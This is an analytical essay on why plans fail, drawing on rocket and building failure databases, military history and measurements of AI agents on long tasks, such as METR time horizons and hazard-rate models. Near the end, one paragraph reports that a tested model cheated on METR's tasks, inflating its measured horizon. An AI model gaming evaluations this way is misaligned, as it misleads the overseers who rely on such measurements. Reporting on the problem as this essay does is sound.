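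A Titan IV launch in April 1999 appears in both studies. Someone preparing the flight software entered an exponent as zero instead of one, which made the upper stage tumble and left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit. The people who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice the mistake. Engineers tested it with default values instead of the flight values, and staff at the launch site saw something unusual but did not investigate it thoroughly.

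Schultz coded this as a process error, while Williams and colleagues attributed it to testing, engineering, process, software and communication. The original error was a slip that even a brilliant engineer could have made, but a planner who insisted on testing with the real flight values would probably have caught it. It is therefore fair to call the failure either an execution error or a planning failure, and a table that allows only one main cause leaves out half of the explanation.

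### First flights and mature rockets

If missing knowledge matters most when people do something new, new rockets should fail more often than old ones, and for different reasons. They do fail more often. The Space Review's *First flight facts* counts 29 rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002 and did not derive directly from an existing rocket. Fourteen of those first flights (48 percent) failed, compared with about 6 percent of all launches since 1980. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) lists 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first flights of different rocket families, going back to Sputnik.

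*Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports a much lower rate of 15 failures in 151 first and second flights, or about one in ten. It uses NASA's early-failure database, which runs to the end of 2017. But it includes only American developers with at least five previous successful launches, and it counts a rocket as new even if only the engine, upper stage or arrangement of boosters had changed. In The Space Review's count, experienced companies launching rockets that really were new failed on 33 percent of first flights. These figures suggest that the degree of novelty greatly affects the failure rate, even for experienced developers.

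If the 6 percent failure rate for all launches measures the ordinary friction of launching a rocket, newness accounts for 42 of the 48 percentage points of risk on a first flight. Those 42 points include slips as well as missing knowledge, because people make more slips when they have never assembled a particular rocket. Cross and Vesely list installation errors and poor quality control alongside design errors as causes of early failures. The Pegasus XL suffered from both missing knowledge and slips. It failed in 1994 because its autopilot used incorrect aerodynamic values, and again in 1995 because somebody had assembled a ring between two stages incorrectly.

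The causes in Schultz's list vary with how new the rocket was. All seven failures coded as design errors happened within the first three flights of a new rocket or a new version of one. Workmanship errors also occurred on well-established rockets, including Atlas-Centaurs numbered 70, 71 and 74. We would expect this pattern if flying gradually exposes what the designers didn't know but doesn't stop people from making slips.

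Williams and colleagues found no such pattern. The development failures they studied were very similar to failures of operational rockets. Their evidence is thin, since only eight of the 21 rocket failures they analysed were from development, and four of those were of the same Soviet moon rocket, the N-1. Schultz's list has only seven design errors, but it seems the better guide because it covers every failure in a defined set of launches.

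In The Space Review's count, companies with no experience failed on 73 percent of their first flights, compared with 33 percent for experienced organisations. Both groups face the same physics, so much of the gap presumably comes from what experienced organisations have learned, including habits that nobody wrote down. Beginners may also have had less money.

A first flight did not fill the gaps in knowledge. Experienced companies failed on 38 percent of second flights, slightly more than on first flights, and new rockets as a whole failed at least twice as often as average for at least their first eight launches. A flight that ends early reveals one fatal fault but hides any that would have appeared later. Falcon 1 failed three times, each time exposing a different fault.

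Cross and Vesely estimate that the risk for a hypothetical new rocket falls from 1 in 7 on its first flight to 1 in 75 after ten. They calculate this drop by assuming that all ten flights succeed, and ten straight successes would raise the estimate of a rocket's reliability even if engineers had changed nothing. Their chart of actual flights, in which failures become more or less random after about the tenth, is better evidence of learning.

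### Why the figures lean towards human error

Investigators usually want to prevent the next failure, so they look for something that people could have done differently. NASA builds this into its definition of a root cause, which must be an organisational factor. An investigator who applied that definition strictly could never name a broken part as the root cause, though Williams and colleagues did allow for hardware failures.

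STRUCTURE magazine's *Unrecognized Knowledge* notes that forensic engineers usually look for the technical cause of a failure, and that litigation often doesn't require them to investigate further. They may therefore report a weak joint but not the rushed design work that led to it.

Some schemes have no category for chance. Sowers's absence, ignorance and rejection add up to 100 percent, so even a failure in a freak storm would have to be assigned to one of them. The engineer Kaminetzky held that all failures are human errors, due to ignorance, carelessness or greed. In Walker's survey, higher safety factors would not have prevented 90 percent of structural failures, and these are described as gross human errors. But that group includes 7 percent that Walker attributed to "unforeseeable" misuse, sabotage, natural catastrophe and deterioration.

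Schultz recorded the 1987 loss of an Atlas-Centaur in a thunderstorm as a process error. This is reasonable, because the launch team could have waited for better weather, but nobody could have predicted whether lightning would hit that rocket. When bad luck ruins a plan, somebody could almost always have made the plan more robust, so an investigator who looks for a human contribution will generally find one.

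The source of the cases also affects the result. In *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, Terwel, Boot and Nelisse compared three Dutch collections containing 741 cases.

| Source | Main cause in the design phase | Force majeure and other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reports | 15% | 17% |
| Arbitration awards | 26% | 1%, with no separate entry for force majeure |
| Confidential reports | 61% | No such category |

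All three collections cover one small country over roughly the same period. They differ largely because building inspectors and engineers sent in most of the confidential reports, often about faults they had caught on paper before anything broke, while journalists write about collapsed roofs. Frühwald and colleagues warn that failure surveys are also always incomplete and biased because the people involved often have a strong interest in concealing what happened.

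Ren cites the argument that "human error" is only a label that people apply in hindsight. In 2003, five balconies collapsed at a new apartment building in Maastricht, killing two people. During construction, somebody had noticed cracks in the lowest balcony slab, and the builders had added a steel support that seemed to solve the problem. A criminal court later fined the engineer responsible for the design €22,500, partly because nobody had investigated the cracks further.

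The court may well have been right, but judging how foreseeable the collapse was also requires knowing how often builders find cracks, patch them and have no further trouble. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate that the Dutch building industry makes about 20,000 mistakes a year. Their three collections span more than 20 years, so by that estimate they contain fewer than one in 500 of the mistakes made in that time.

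The rocket studies leave out harmless faults too. Schultz reports a statistically significant correlation between each type of error and launch failure. That result was almost inevitable, because Schultz recorded causes only for failed launches and in effect gave every successful launch a score of zero. Williams and colleagues likewise assigned zero to all 338 successes in their sample. If SpaceX's second Falcon 1 had reached orbit, it would also have scored zero, despite its other anomalies.

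Success can help cause a later failure. When part of the roof of FC Twente's football stadium collapsed during construction in 2011, killing two people, the Dutch Safety Board partly blamed unjustified trust between the contractors. The same firms had successfully built an earlier extension there together in 2008. A database of failures includes only the later job, so it can't show how often loose supervision does no harm.

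### What a smarter planner could have fixed

None of these studies examined whether greater intelligence would have prevented the failures, but their categories allow a rough estimate. The narrow count below includes only cases where the planners seem to have lacked an available fact or idea. The broad count adds cases where a better planner might have intervened in some other way, such as by insisting on a check.

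| Records | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Sowers, about 500 civil engineering failures | 33%: did not know the technology | 88%: also those who rejected it |
| Matousek and Schneider, 723 cases of damage | 26%: did not consider the hazard | 68%: also those who considered it wrongly or too little |
| Schultz, 31 launch failures | 23%: design errors | 71%: everything except workmanship |
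| Williams and colleagues, root causes in 54 cases | 25%: engineering and systems engineering errors | 87%: all human factors |
| Graber and colleagues, 100 diagnostic errors | Few: faulty knowledge | 74%: any fault in the doctor's thinking |

The broad count gives a percentage 2.5 to 3.5 times as high as the narrow count, and the ratio is much larger in medicine. This gap is bigger than any difference between buildings and rockets, so a single percentage from this literature mostly reflects a choice about how to code failures.

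The true share could also lie outside these ranges. Even the narrow counts include some gaps that only observation could have closed, such as the collision on the third Falcon 1 flight, which Schultz counts as a design error. Conversely, Sowers's 12 percent of cases with no adequate technology might include a few where a good enough engineer would have invented one.

The broad count for diagnosis seems the most reasonable of the five, because a better thinker is better at putting findings together. The broad counts for buildings and rockets assume a planner with authority as well as intelligence, who can pay for the soil survey, delay the launch and send someone to count the dowels. If the client refuses to spend the money, a brilliant engineer is not much better off than an ordinary one.

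Adding up causes is also difficult because a single failure can have several, and the diagnostic errors had an average of 5.9 factors each. If removing any one factor would have prevented the error, better thinking would have prevented 74 of the 100 cases and better organisation 65, with 46 cases counted in both numbers. If some factors only made the error more likely, both numbers are too high. The shares of failures that different remedies would prevent don't have to add up to 100 percent, and there may be no single share that can be attributed to ignorance.

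The figures for chance, seven no-fault diagnoses in 100 and one random part failure in 54 space cases, include only failures in which investigators found nothing else to blame. They leave out cases where chance was one cause among several. In the snowy winter of 2005–06, the roof of an ice rink at Bad Reichenhall in Germany collapsed and killed people. Frühwald and colleagues report that the glue in its beams could not withstand humid air, that the roof had often leaked, and that the structural calculations contained errors. A better designer would have chosen another glue, but a mild winter might also have kept the roof up for another year.

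## What causes failures in war

Lost battles rarely get the technical investigation that follows a rocket failure. Most of the evidence on why military plans fail comes from historians, who choose which defeats to study, and in each case an enemy was trying to cause the failure. The best figures come from fights between aircraft, which involve few people, last only minutes and usually have a clear loser.

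### The attacker nobody saw

Watts used air combat to test whether better technology was reducing friction. From 18 December 1971 to 12 January 1973, American and North Vietnamese fighters fought 112 engagements that each destroyed at least one aircraft, and analysts later reconstructed them in detail. Of the crews on both sides who lost their aircraft, 81 percent either did not know they were under attack or noticed too late to do anything useful. Erich Hartmann, a German pilot credited with 352 kills in the Second World War, was sure, from memory, that 80 percent of his victims did not know he was there before he opened fire.

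Watts calls this a deficit of *situation awareness*, the knowledge of where everyone in the fight is, what they are doing and where they will soon be, and treats it as a sign of friction. But most of these crews didn't know where an enemy aircraft was, and knowing would have changed what they did. This is a knowledge gap that only observation can close, because a pilot can't deduce that there is a MiG behind him, although a wise one checks behind him more often. If a pilot had learned to keep checking but forgot to, the loss was partly an execution error. The 81 percent figure doesn't separate those cases.

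The figure also covers only engagements in which somebody lost an aircraft. If 81 percent of the crews that survived an attack were also unaware, awareness would have made no difference to survival. That seems very unlikely, but the count of losses can't rule it out.

Experiments are useful evidence about failure in combat because they record survivors as well as losses. In the late 1970s, American pilots fought mock battles over an instrumented range in Nevada in trials called ACEVAL (Air Combat Evaluation). F-15s and F-14s flew against F-5Es, which stood in for Soviet-built MiG-21s. The designers varied the number of aircraft on each side, from one against one to four against four, and whether ground controllers gave either side an initial advantage. The trials required 360 valid engagements. Lieutenant Colonel Dvorchak, who helped analyse the data, concluded that human interactions had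 influenced the outcomes five times as much as the variables under test.

That ratio is one analyst's interpretation, and Watts reports that opinions about the trials still differed widely in 1979. The rules also handicapped the better-equipped side because pilots had to identify a target by eye before firing, which wasted much of the range of their radar-guided missiles.

Simulator trials of a new missile, the AMRAAM, removed much of this handicap. Starting in 1981, crews from ordinary operational units fought more than 1,200 simulated engagements. In half of the standard trials, the side with the new missile could fire at targets beyond visual range. Better equipment improved that side's ratio of kills to losses, but situation awareness was still the most important factor, and very small differences decided most individual fights.

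One reason plans fail in large air fights is that crews must keep deciding who will attack whom, with only seconds to choose and while turning hard. Billy Sparks, a former combat pilot who had worked on several air combat tests, had never seen anyone do this perfectly with four or more aircraft on each side.

A data link called JTIDS later showed each pilot where friends and enemies were and which targets the other pilots in the flight had chosen. F-15s with the link flew against a combination of F-15s and radar aircraft much like the one that had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without a loss in 1991, and won by four to one or better. This is good evidence that missing information had caused much of the trouble. Some of the gain must also have come from easier coordination, and difficulty in coordinating is closer to friction in the narrow sense.

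Equipment has changed which skills matter in air combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Constant of Air Combat* describes a later study by the analyst John Stillion of some 1,450 engagements fought since 1965. As missiles improved and radar aircraft came into use, pilots fought at much longer range, and the ability to outmanoeuvre an opponent became less important.

### Two failures over Iraq

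The 1991 air campaign against Iraq failed in two ways that Watts groups together as general friction. On the second and third nights, more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft failed or were abandoned because of low cloud over Baghdad. The F-117s dropped laser-guided bombs, and a laser cannot mark a target through cloud. A perfect forecast would have spared the crews a wasted trip, but it would not have made the strikes possible. The coalition's chief air planner came to regard weather as his "number-one problem".

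The other failure was the attempt to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme. Bombs hit many of the facilities that planners knew about, but by the last days of the war the planners had identified fewer than half of the sites. They had also misunderstood how the programme worked. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq switched from plutonium, which needs large reactors that are easy to bomb, to enriched uranium. Many people in the West believed that its efforts had gone mostly dormant for five or six years. Iraq pursued three methods of enrichment at once, bought equipment through front companies, deceived international inspectors and built decoy facilities. Other inspectors worked this out on the ground in the months after the war.

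The two failures call for different remedies. The campaign lasted 43 days, so a crew that could not see its target one night might try again on another. Such slack helps with bad weather, but not with a site that planners don't know about. A better thinker might have suspected that a government that had lost a reactor to an air raid would hide the next one. That suspicion would have been a good reason to search harder, but it would not have revealed where the hidden sites were.

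Both a knowledge gap and friction hampered the ground offensive. The coalition wanted to trap and destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. Fighting in late January taught the American marines in the east that Iraqi units were weaker than expected, and they replanned to reach Kuwait City in three days. The army corps that were to close the trap from the west still expected to need seven to ten days. The western attack began early, after reports that the Iraqis were preparing to leave, but one corps then halted for the night, and the weather was some of the worst of the campaign. By the fourth day the theatre commander did not know where his leading forces were. Part of the Guard escaped. The coalition already had the marines' information and could have used it to resolve the mismatch between the two timetables, but most of the other problems were due to friction.

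### Failures to learn, anticipate and adapt

*Military Misfortunes* (1990), by Eliot Cohen and John Gooch, is the best-known attempt to sort military disasters by type. Cohen and Gooch thought earlier writers had been too quick to blame a stupid general or the "military mind". They borrowed from Perrow's work on accidents and looked for the important tasks that people at each level of an organisation had left undone.

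Cohen and Gooch's *Military Misfortunes* (1990) describes three kinds of failure. An organisation fails to learn when it ignores lessons available from its own or others' recent experience. It fails to anticipate when it doesn't prepare for a move it could have foreseen, and it fails to adapt when it can't cope with the circumstances it meets. Doughty (1990) notes in a review that the book calls two kinds together an "aggregate" failure and all three a "catastrophic" one. Its example of a catastrophic failure is the French collapse of 1940.

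*Military Misfortunes*, by Eliot Cohen and John Gooch, uses the American defence against German submarines in 1942 as its case of a failure to learn. The British had been fighting submarines for more than two years and relied on convoys, naval intelligence and routes that avoided known danger. Canada had done the same from the start. According to Legion Magazine, the British also warned of "a heavy concentration" of submarines between New York and Cape Race in Newfoundland. Even so, Small Wars Journal recounts that German submarines sank many ships sailing without escorts just off the lit-up American shore.

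Miller, Jappert and Jackson describe military leaders who blamed equipment shortages for problems that were organisational and operational. They attribute the recovery mainly to America's willingness to adopt the proven convoy methods and to the mobilisation of its resources. Reorganisation took longer; according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *ASW─Will We Ever Learn?*, the navy centralised coordination of the American effort in 1943 by creating a special command, the Tenth Fleet.

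Reasoning could have closed most of this gap, because an ally had already learned what worked and was willing to share it. Shortages may explain some of the missing escorts, but the lights on the coast could have been turned off without any warships.

The three categories don't correspond exactly to knowledge gaps and friction. Failures to learn nearly always come from gaps that reasoning could close. Failures to anticipate can come from such gaps too, or from an enemy decision that nobody could observe. A failure to adapt may have nothing to do with knowledge, as when a commander sees the opportunity but his orders take a day to reach the troops.

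Cohen and Gooch also emphasise organisations so much that it is hard to say what a better commander could have done. They accept that General Matthew Ridgway made a real difference in Korea when he took over the American Eighth Army after its defeat in late 1950. A better planner can evidently help, then, even when the organisation is at fault, at least if the planner has the authority to change it.

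### Why warnings fail

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that some failures of military intelligence are inevitable even when somebody has the relevant information. He attributes the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less to analysts who fail to detect the data. If he is right, collecting more facts will prevent fewer surprises than one might hope.

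The attack on Pearl Harbor is the standard example. American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic code, and Watts recounts the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's finding that the United States had never had such a complete picture of an enemy. But the useful clues were mixed in with many irrelevant ones, and earlier alerts had been false alarms.

Lack of warning is an even weaker explanation for the failure in the Philippines. News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck the Philippines, but the American commanders were slow to respond. They believed that Japanese fighters lacked the range to reach them from Formosa, now Taiwan, and that all six of Japan's large aircraft carriers were busy at Pearl Harbor. They were right about the carriers, but the fighters did have the range. More careful commanders might have noticed how much depended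 on one estimate of the fighters' range and prepared for an attack anyway.

A warning can also discredit the person who gives it if no attack follows. Betts notes that the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, warned of an attack in May and lost credibility with his colleagues when none came. In October, he could not persuade them that an attack was coming. According to Watts, scholars now think that the Arab governments changed their minds at the last moment in May. If so, Elazar's first warning may have been sound.

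A forecaster who is right most of the time can still miss the rare events that matter most. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was "only wrong twice". He was right in about 96 percent of years but failed to predict either world war.

The obvious remedies tend to conflict. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American policymakers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. A year earlier they had made the opposite mistake and dismissed signs of war because analysts had concluded that war was unlikely. A rule that prevented either error would have encouraged the other. Betts similarly argues that assuming the worst, appointing a devil's advocate and reorganising the agencies each either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. The CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*,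 a review of a later book by Betts, reports his view that better procedures bring only marginal improvement.

Engelsberg Ideas' *The misfortunes of war* reports that the Israelis had a copy of Hamas's plan before the attack of 7 October 2023, and that senior officers ignored junior soldiers who described the preparations. Israel's leaders knew how Hamas would carry out an attack but misjudged whether it intended to. They believed that Hamas had become more interested in governing Gaza than in attacking, and the army had moved many battalions elsewhere.

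Betts makes a strong case that reorganisation will not end surprise. He makes a weaker case that better judgement could do little to prevent it, because he attributes surprise mainly to the way leaders think. Leaders less attached to comfortable beliefs would have avoided some of these surprises but still suffered others, because an enemy can change the date of an attack.

### Whether sensors and computers have reduced friction

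The lopsided victory in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged people to think that technology would soon remove most of the friction and gaps in knowledge that cause plans to fail. One study at a Washington policy centre predicted that American forces would have information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy" and that the enemy would have none.

Watts doubted this. He held that the difference between the two sides' friction matters more than the total, so he suggested two rough measures of that difference. One is how quickly each side observes, decides and acts. The other is how many workable options each side has left.

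Watts compared friction in Germany's conquest of France in 1940 and the Gulf War of 1991. In both, the loser was like a chess player whose opponent gets two moves for every one. Both winners also let part of the beaten army escape. In 1940, some 338,000 Allied troops got away from Dunkirk. Watts concluded that the imbalance of friction between the two sides was about as large in 1991 as in 1940, if not slightly larger.

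This is weak evidence that technology had not reduced friction. Watts chose two one-sided campaigns and admits that he knows of no way to measure friction as a whole. An imbalance can also stay the same while both sides' friction falls. If one side moves twice as fast as the other, it will still do so after both sides' delays are cut in half.

The idea of relative friction is more useful for predicting what happens when the other side catches up. Watts expected that if both sides had a data link like JTIDS, the advantage would return to whichever pilots used it better. The war in Ukraine has produced several examples of this. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War* (Kunertova and Herzog, 2024) describes how Ukraine's large Turkish drones made headlines early in the war and then became easy targets for Russian jamming and air defences. Small commercial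 drones endangered their own users once Russia began using a system that detected them.

Skill matters a lot even with cheap, simple equipment. Many Ukrainian units fly small drones into their targets by watching a video feed. Hit rates of 10 to 15 percent are common in newly formed units whose commanders owe their jobs to political connections, while expert units reach 70 or 80 percent. The expert units may also get better equipment and easier targets, so training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the limits of the technology don't explain most of a poor unit's misses.

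Drones add their own sources of friction. Wind and rain ground them, cold drains their batteries, and many depend on satellite internet from companies that may not always agree to supply it. Losing one network could disable every drone that uses it, a common-cause failure.

Better sensors on both sides can also make a plan harder to carry out. Russia built its fortifications in southern Ukraine in full view of Ukrainian and Western surveillance, so Ukraine had an excellent picture of them before its offensive of June 2023. But the Russians could also see where the attack would fall, and according to Engelsberg Ideas, the lack of surprise was the most significant reason it failed. Ukraine's new brigades usually managed to attack with only a company at a time. More information would not have solved the problem of the minefields, because the brigades' engineers were too few and too poorly equipped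 to clear them.

Russia's attack on Kyiv in 2022 failed partly because the Russians lacked knowledge. They could see Ukrainian units well enough but grossly underestimated their will to fight, and expected to subdue the country in ten days. They also kept the invasion secret from many of their own troops, who therefore had no chance to prepare. Secrecy had similarly hampered the helicopter crews in Operation Eagle Claw, the failed US attempt to rescue hostages in Iran in 1980.

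Writers in 2025 still warned against trusting the digital picture too much. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that armies increasingly fight a one-dimensional digital representation of the enemy. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) holds that Western countries overrate unmanned systems and underrate the need for large numbers of people. Neither claim is based on a measurement of friction, but they raise the plausible new problem that a commander with a detailed screen may stop asking what it leaves out.

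Gardner expects friction to last as long as humans take part in war. The evidence supports a slightly more specific claim, that sensors and data links are very good at locating things that can be observed, such as a fighter or a minefield, but help much less with an enemy's intentions and do little to make up for a brigade's poor training.

### What nobody has counted

No one has taken a representative sample of military plans and counted how many failed for each cause. The closest available data is the set of 112 air engagements, which covers one kind of fighting in one war. Cohen and Gooch chose five cases that were all disasters, so their book, like the engineering databases, leaves out plans that succeeded despite similar faults.

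The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure friction using casualty figures. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare*, a company of 200 soldiers has about seven times as large a share of its people exposed to enemy fire as an army group of 100,000, but in intense combat its casualty rate can be up to 70 times as high. Dupuy attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, which builds up in large forces and keeps their weapons from doing as much damage as they could. He found a similar pattern in earlier wars. But this method counts any difference that exposure doesn't explain as friction, and it doesn't explain why any particular plan failed.

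Measuring how often friction and knowledge gaps cause plans to fail would require plans from both sides, including the successful ones, and a record of what each planner knew at the time. Governments keep much of this material secret, and losing armies often destroy theirs. Historians would also disagree about why particular plans failed.

In war, unlike in rocketry, a plan can also fail because it conflicts with an opponent's plan. If two armies each plan to hold the same town, at least one plan must fail, even if both commanders know everything relevant and their troops carry out every order perfectly. The weaker side may lack the means to win. Iraq's air force made mistakes and had bad luck in 1991, but it was never built to fight an opponent as large as the US-led coalition, and even a brilliant planner in Baghdad might have had no better option than to avoid the war.

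## How AI agents fail when they carry out long tasks

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using software tools. Researchers can rerun an agent's task with better information, which nobody can do with a lost battle. When they give the agent the plan and every fact it needs, only execution can go wrong, and agents still make many execution errors. Researchers can also run an agent on the same task several times to see whether it fails every time. Such tests suggest that random slips explain only a minority of failures on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability.

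### Failing with the plan and the facts in hand

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model the knowledge in a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. They also supplied the plan by naming a word on each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

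The experiment tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which had to answer at once without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first addition right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half of its trials by turn 15. An average accuracy of about 95.5 percent per turn is enough to produce that result, whereas a model that stayed at 99 percent would not have reached that point until turn 69. These are execution errors in the strict sense, since the models had already shown that they could do the step.

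Accuracy also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers scored each addition separately and didn't count a wrong total carried over as a new mistake. To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns that a model is given before it answers. When the record contained no mistakes, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But the more wrong answers the researchers put in the record, the more mistakes the models made next. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. Clausewitz expected soldiers to become steadier with experience, but these models became less accurate as their own mistakes accumulated.

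Letting the models reason before answering eliminated self-conditioning, but making them bigger did not. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason first were as accurate when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Deleting the old turns also helped the models that did not reason.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in one go. Even very large models could not reliably manage more than six without it. Among models that reasoned, GPT-5 could do 2,176 and still get the total right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each addition was equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, GPT-5 made about one mistake per 10,000 additions and Gemini about one per 540.

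Adding up numbers is an artificial test, and an ordinary program would do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, the experiment bears on whether intelligence can reduce friction. A brilliant gunner fumbles shells when he is tired, much as a dull one does, but in language models the larger size and longer reasoning that help with planning also reduced slips. A more capable AI system will therefore probably plan better and make fewer mistakes in carrying out its plans.

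### A half-life measured in human time

The best-known measurements of agents on realistic work come from METR, a research nonprofit that gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

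Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in human minutes. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*),

where *T* is the 50 percent horizon. Survival analysts call this a *constant hazard*, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so *T* is the agent's half-life.

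An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula predicts an 80 percent chance of success on tasks 0.32 times as long as the half-life, and a 99 percent chance on tasks about one-seventieth as long. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life at 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 80 percent success on 19-minute tasks. METR's own curve gave 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data.

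Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. An agent's chance of success is then the product of its chances of completing each step, where a step is a minute of human work. If this is right, the steps in a long task need not be harder than those in a short one, but the agent has more chances to make a mistake, and most failures on long tasks are due to friction.

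People did not fit the constant-hazard formula. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the formula would give a success rate of 0.4 percent. Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent because it halves the rate each time the task length doubles, when it should halve it for every additional hour and a half. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the data may mix able people with less able ones, which would also make success fall more slowly.

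### Where the half-life fits badly

Ord has since given up the constant hazard. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

This is the same as the old formula when *k* is 1. If *k* is lower, the chance of success falls faster at first and more slowly later. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect of this difference for an agent and a person with the same 50 percent horizon.

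| Length of task | Constant hazard | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Assuming a constant hazard therefore overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. METR's 2026 figures fit this pattern. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons of six models released between November 2025 and April 2026. Under a constant hazard, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, but in these models it is roughly a quarter to a tenth as long. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, so the half-life formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of nearly four hours, but METR estimated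 70 minutes. The uncertainty for any one model is large, since the 12 hours could be anything from 5 to 61, but all six models have shorter 80 percent horizons than the formula predicts.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about 100-fold in two years. Whatever the right curve is, agents' failure rate on tasks of any given length is dropping quickly.

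A model's measured time horizon depends partly on what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic setup. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Cheating is closer to a violation, like leaving out dowels to save time, than to a slip or ignorance, so it doesn't fit a count that divides all failures between knowledge gaps and friction.

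The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, whereas difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. So an agent's risk of failure is not the same in every human minute, although the half-life formula requires it to be. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but would hardly change the doubling time.

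### Longer tasks or harder ones

The half-life formula treats a long task as a chain of easy steps. A rival explanation, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In a Bradley–Terry model, a player with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the agent's score is its 50 percent horizon and the task's score is its length, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 60/(60 + 15), or 80 percent, chance of completing a 15-minute task. This matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost exactly, since its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes. The wider gaps between the two horizons in 2026 would need a flatter curve.

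The two explanations fit METR's curves about equally well. The first is that agents fail long tasks because they have many chances to make a mistake. The second is that the tasks are too hard for them, in which case the remedy is a more capable agent rather than a more careful one.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a declining hazard doesn't prove that tasks become safer as they go on. Suppose that an agent has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of one kind of work and a 10 percent chance in each hour of another, and that half the tasks are of each kind. It will fail 30 percent of the one-hour tasks and 47 percent of the two-hour tasks. Among agents that survive the first hour, only 24 percent fail in the second. The rate falls because most of the surviving agents are doing the safer kind of work, even though no task has become safer. Ord's title therefore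 claims more than METR's curves can show.

Repeated runs are more informative, and METR normally runs each agent six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had a 50 percent chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only one task in 32. If the proportions were exactly a third each, at most about 17 percent of failed attempts would have succeeded on a second try, because most failures came from tasks that GPT-5 never solved.

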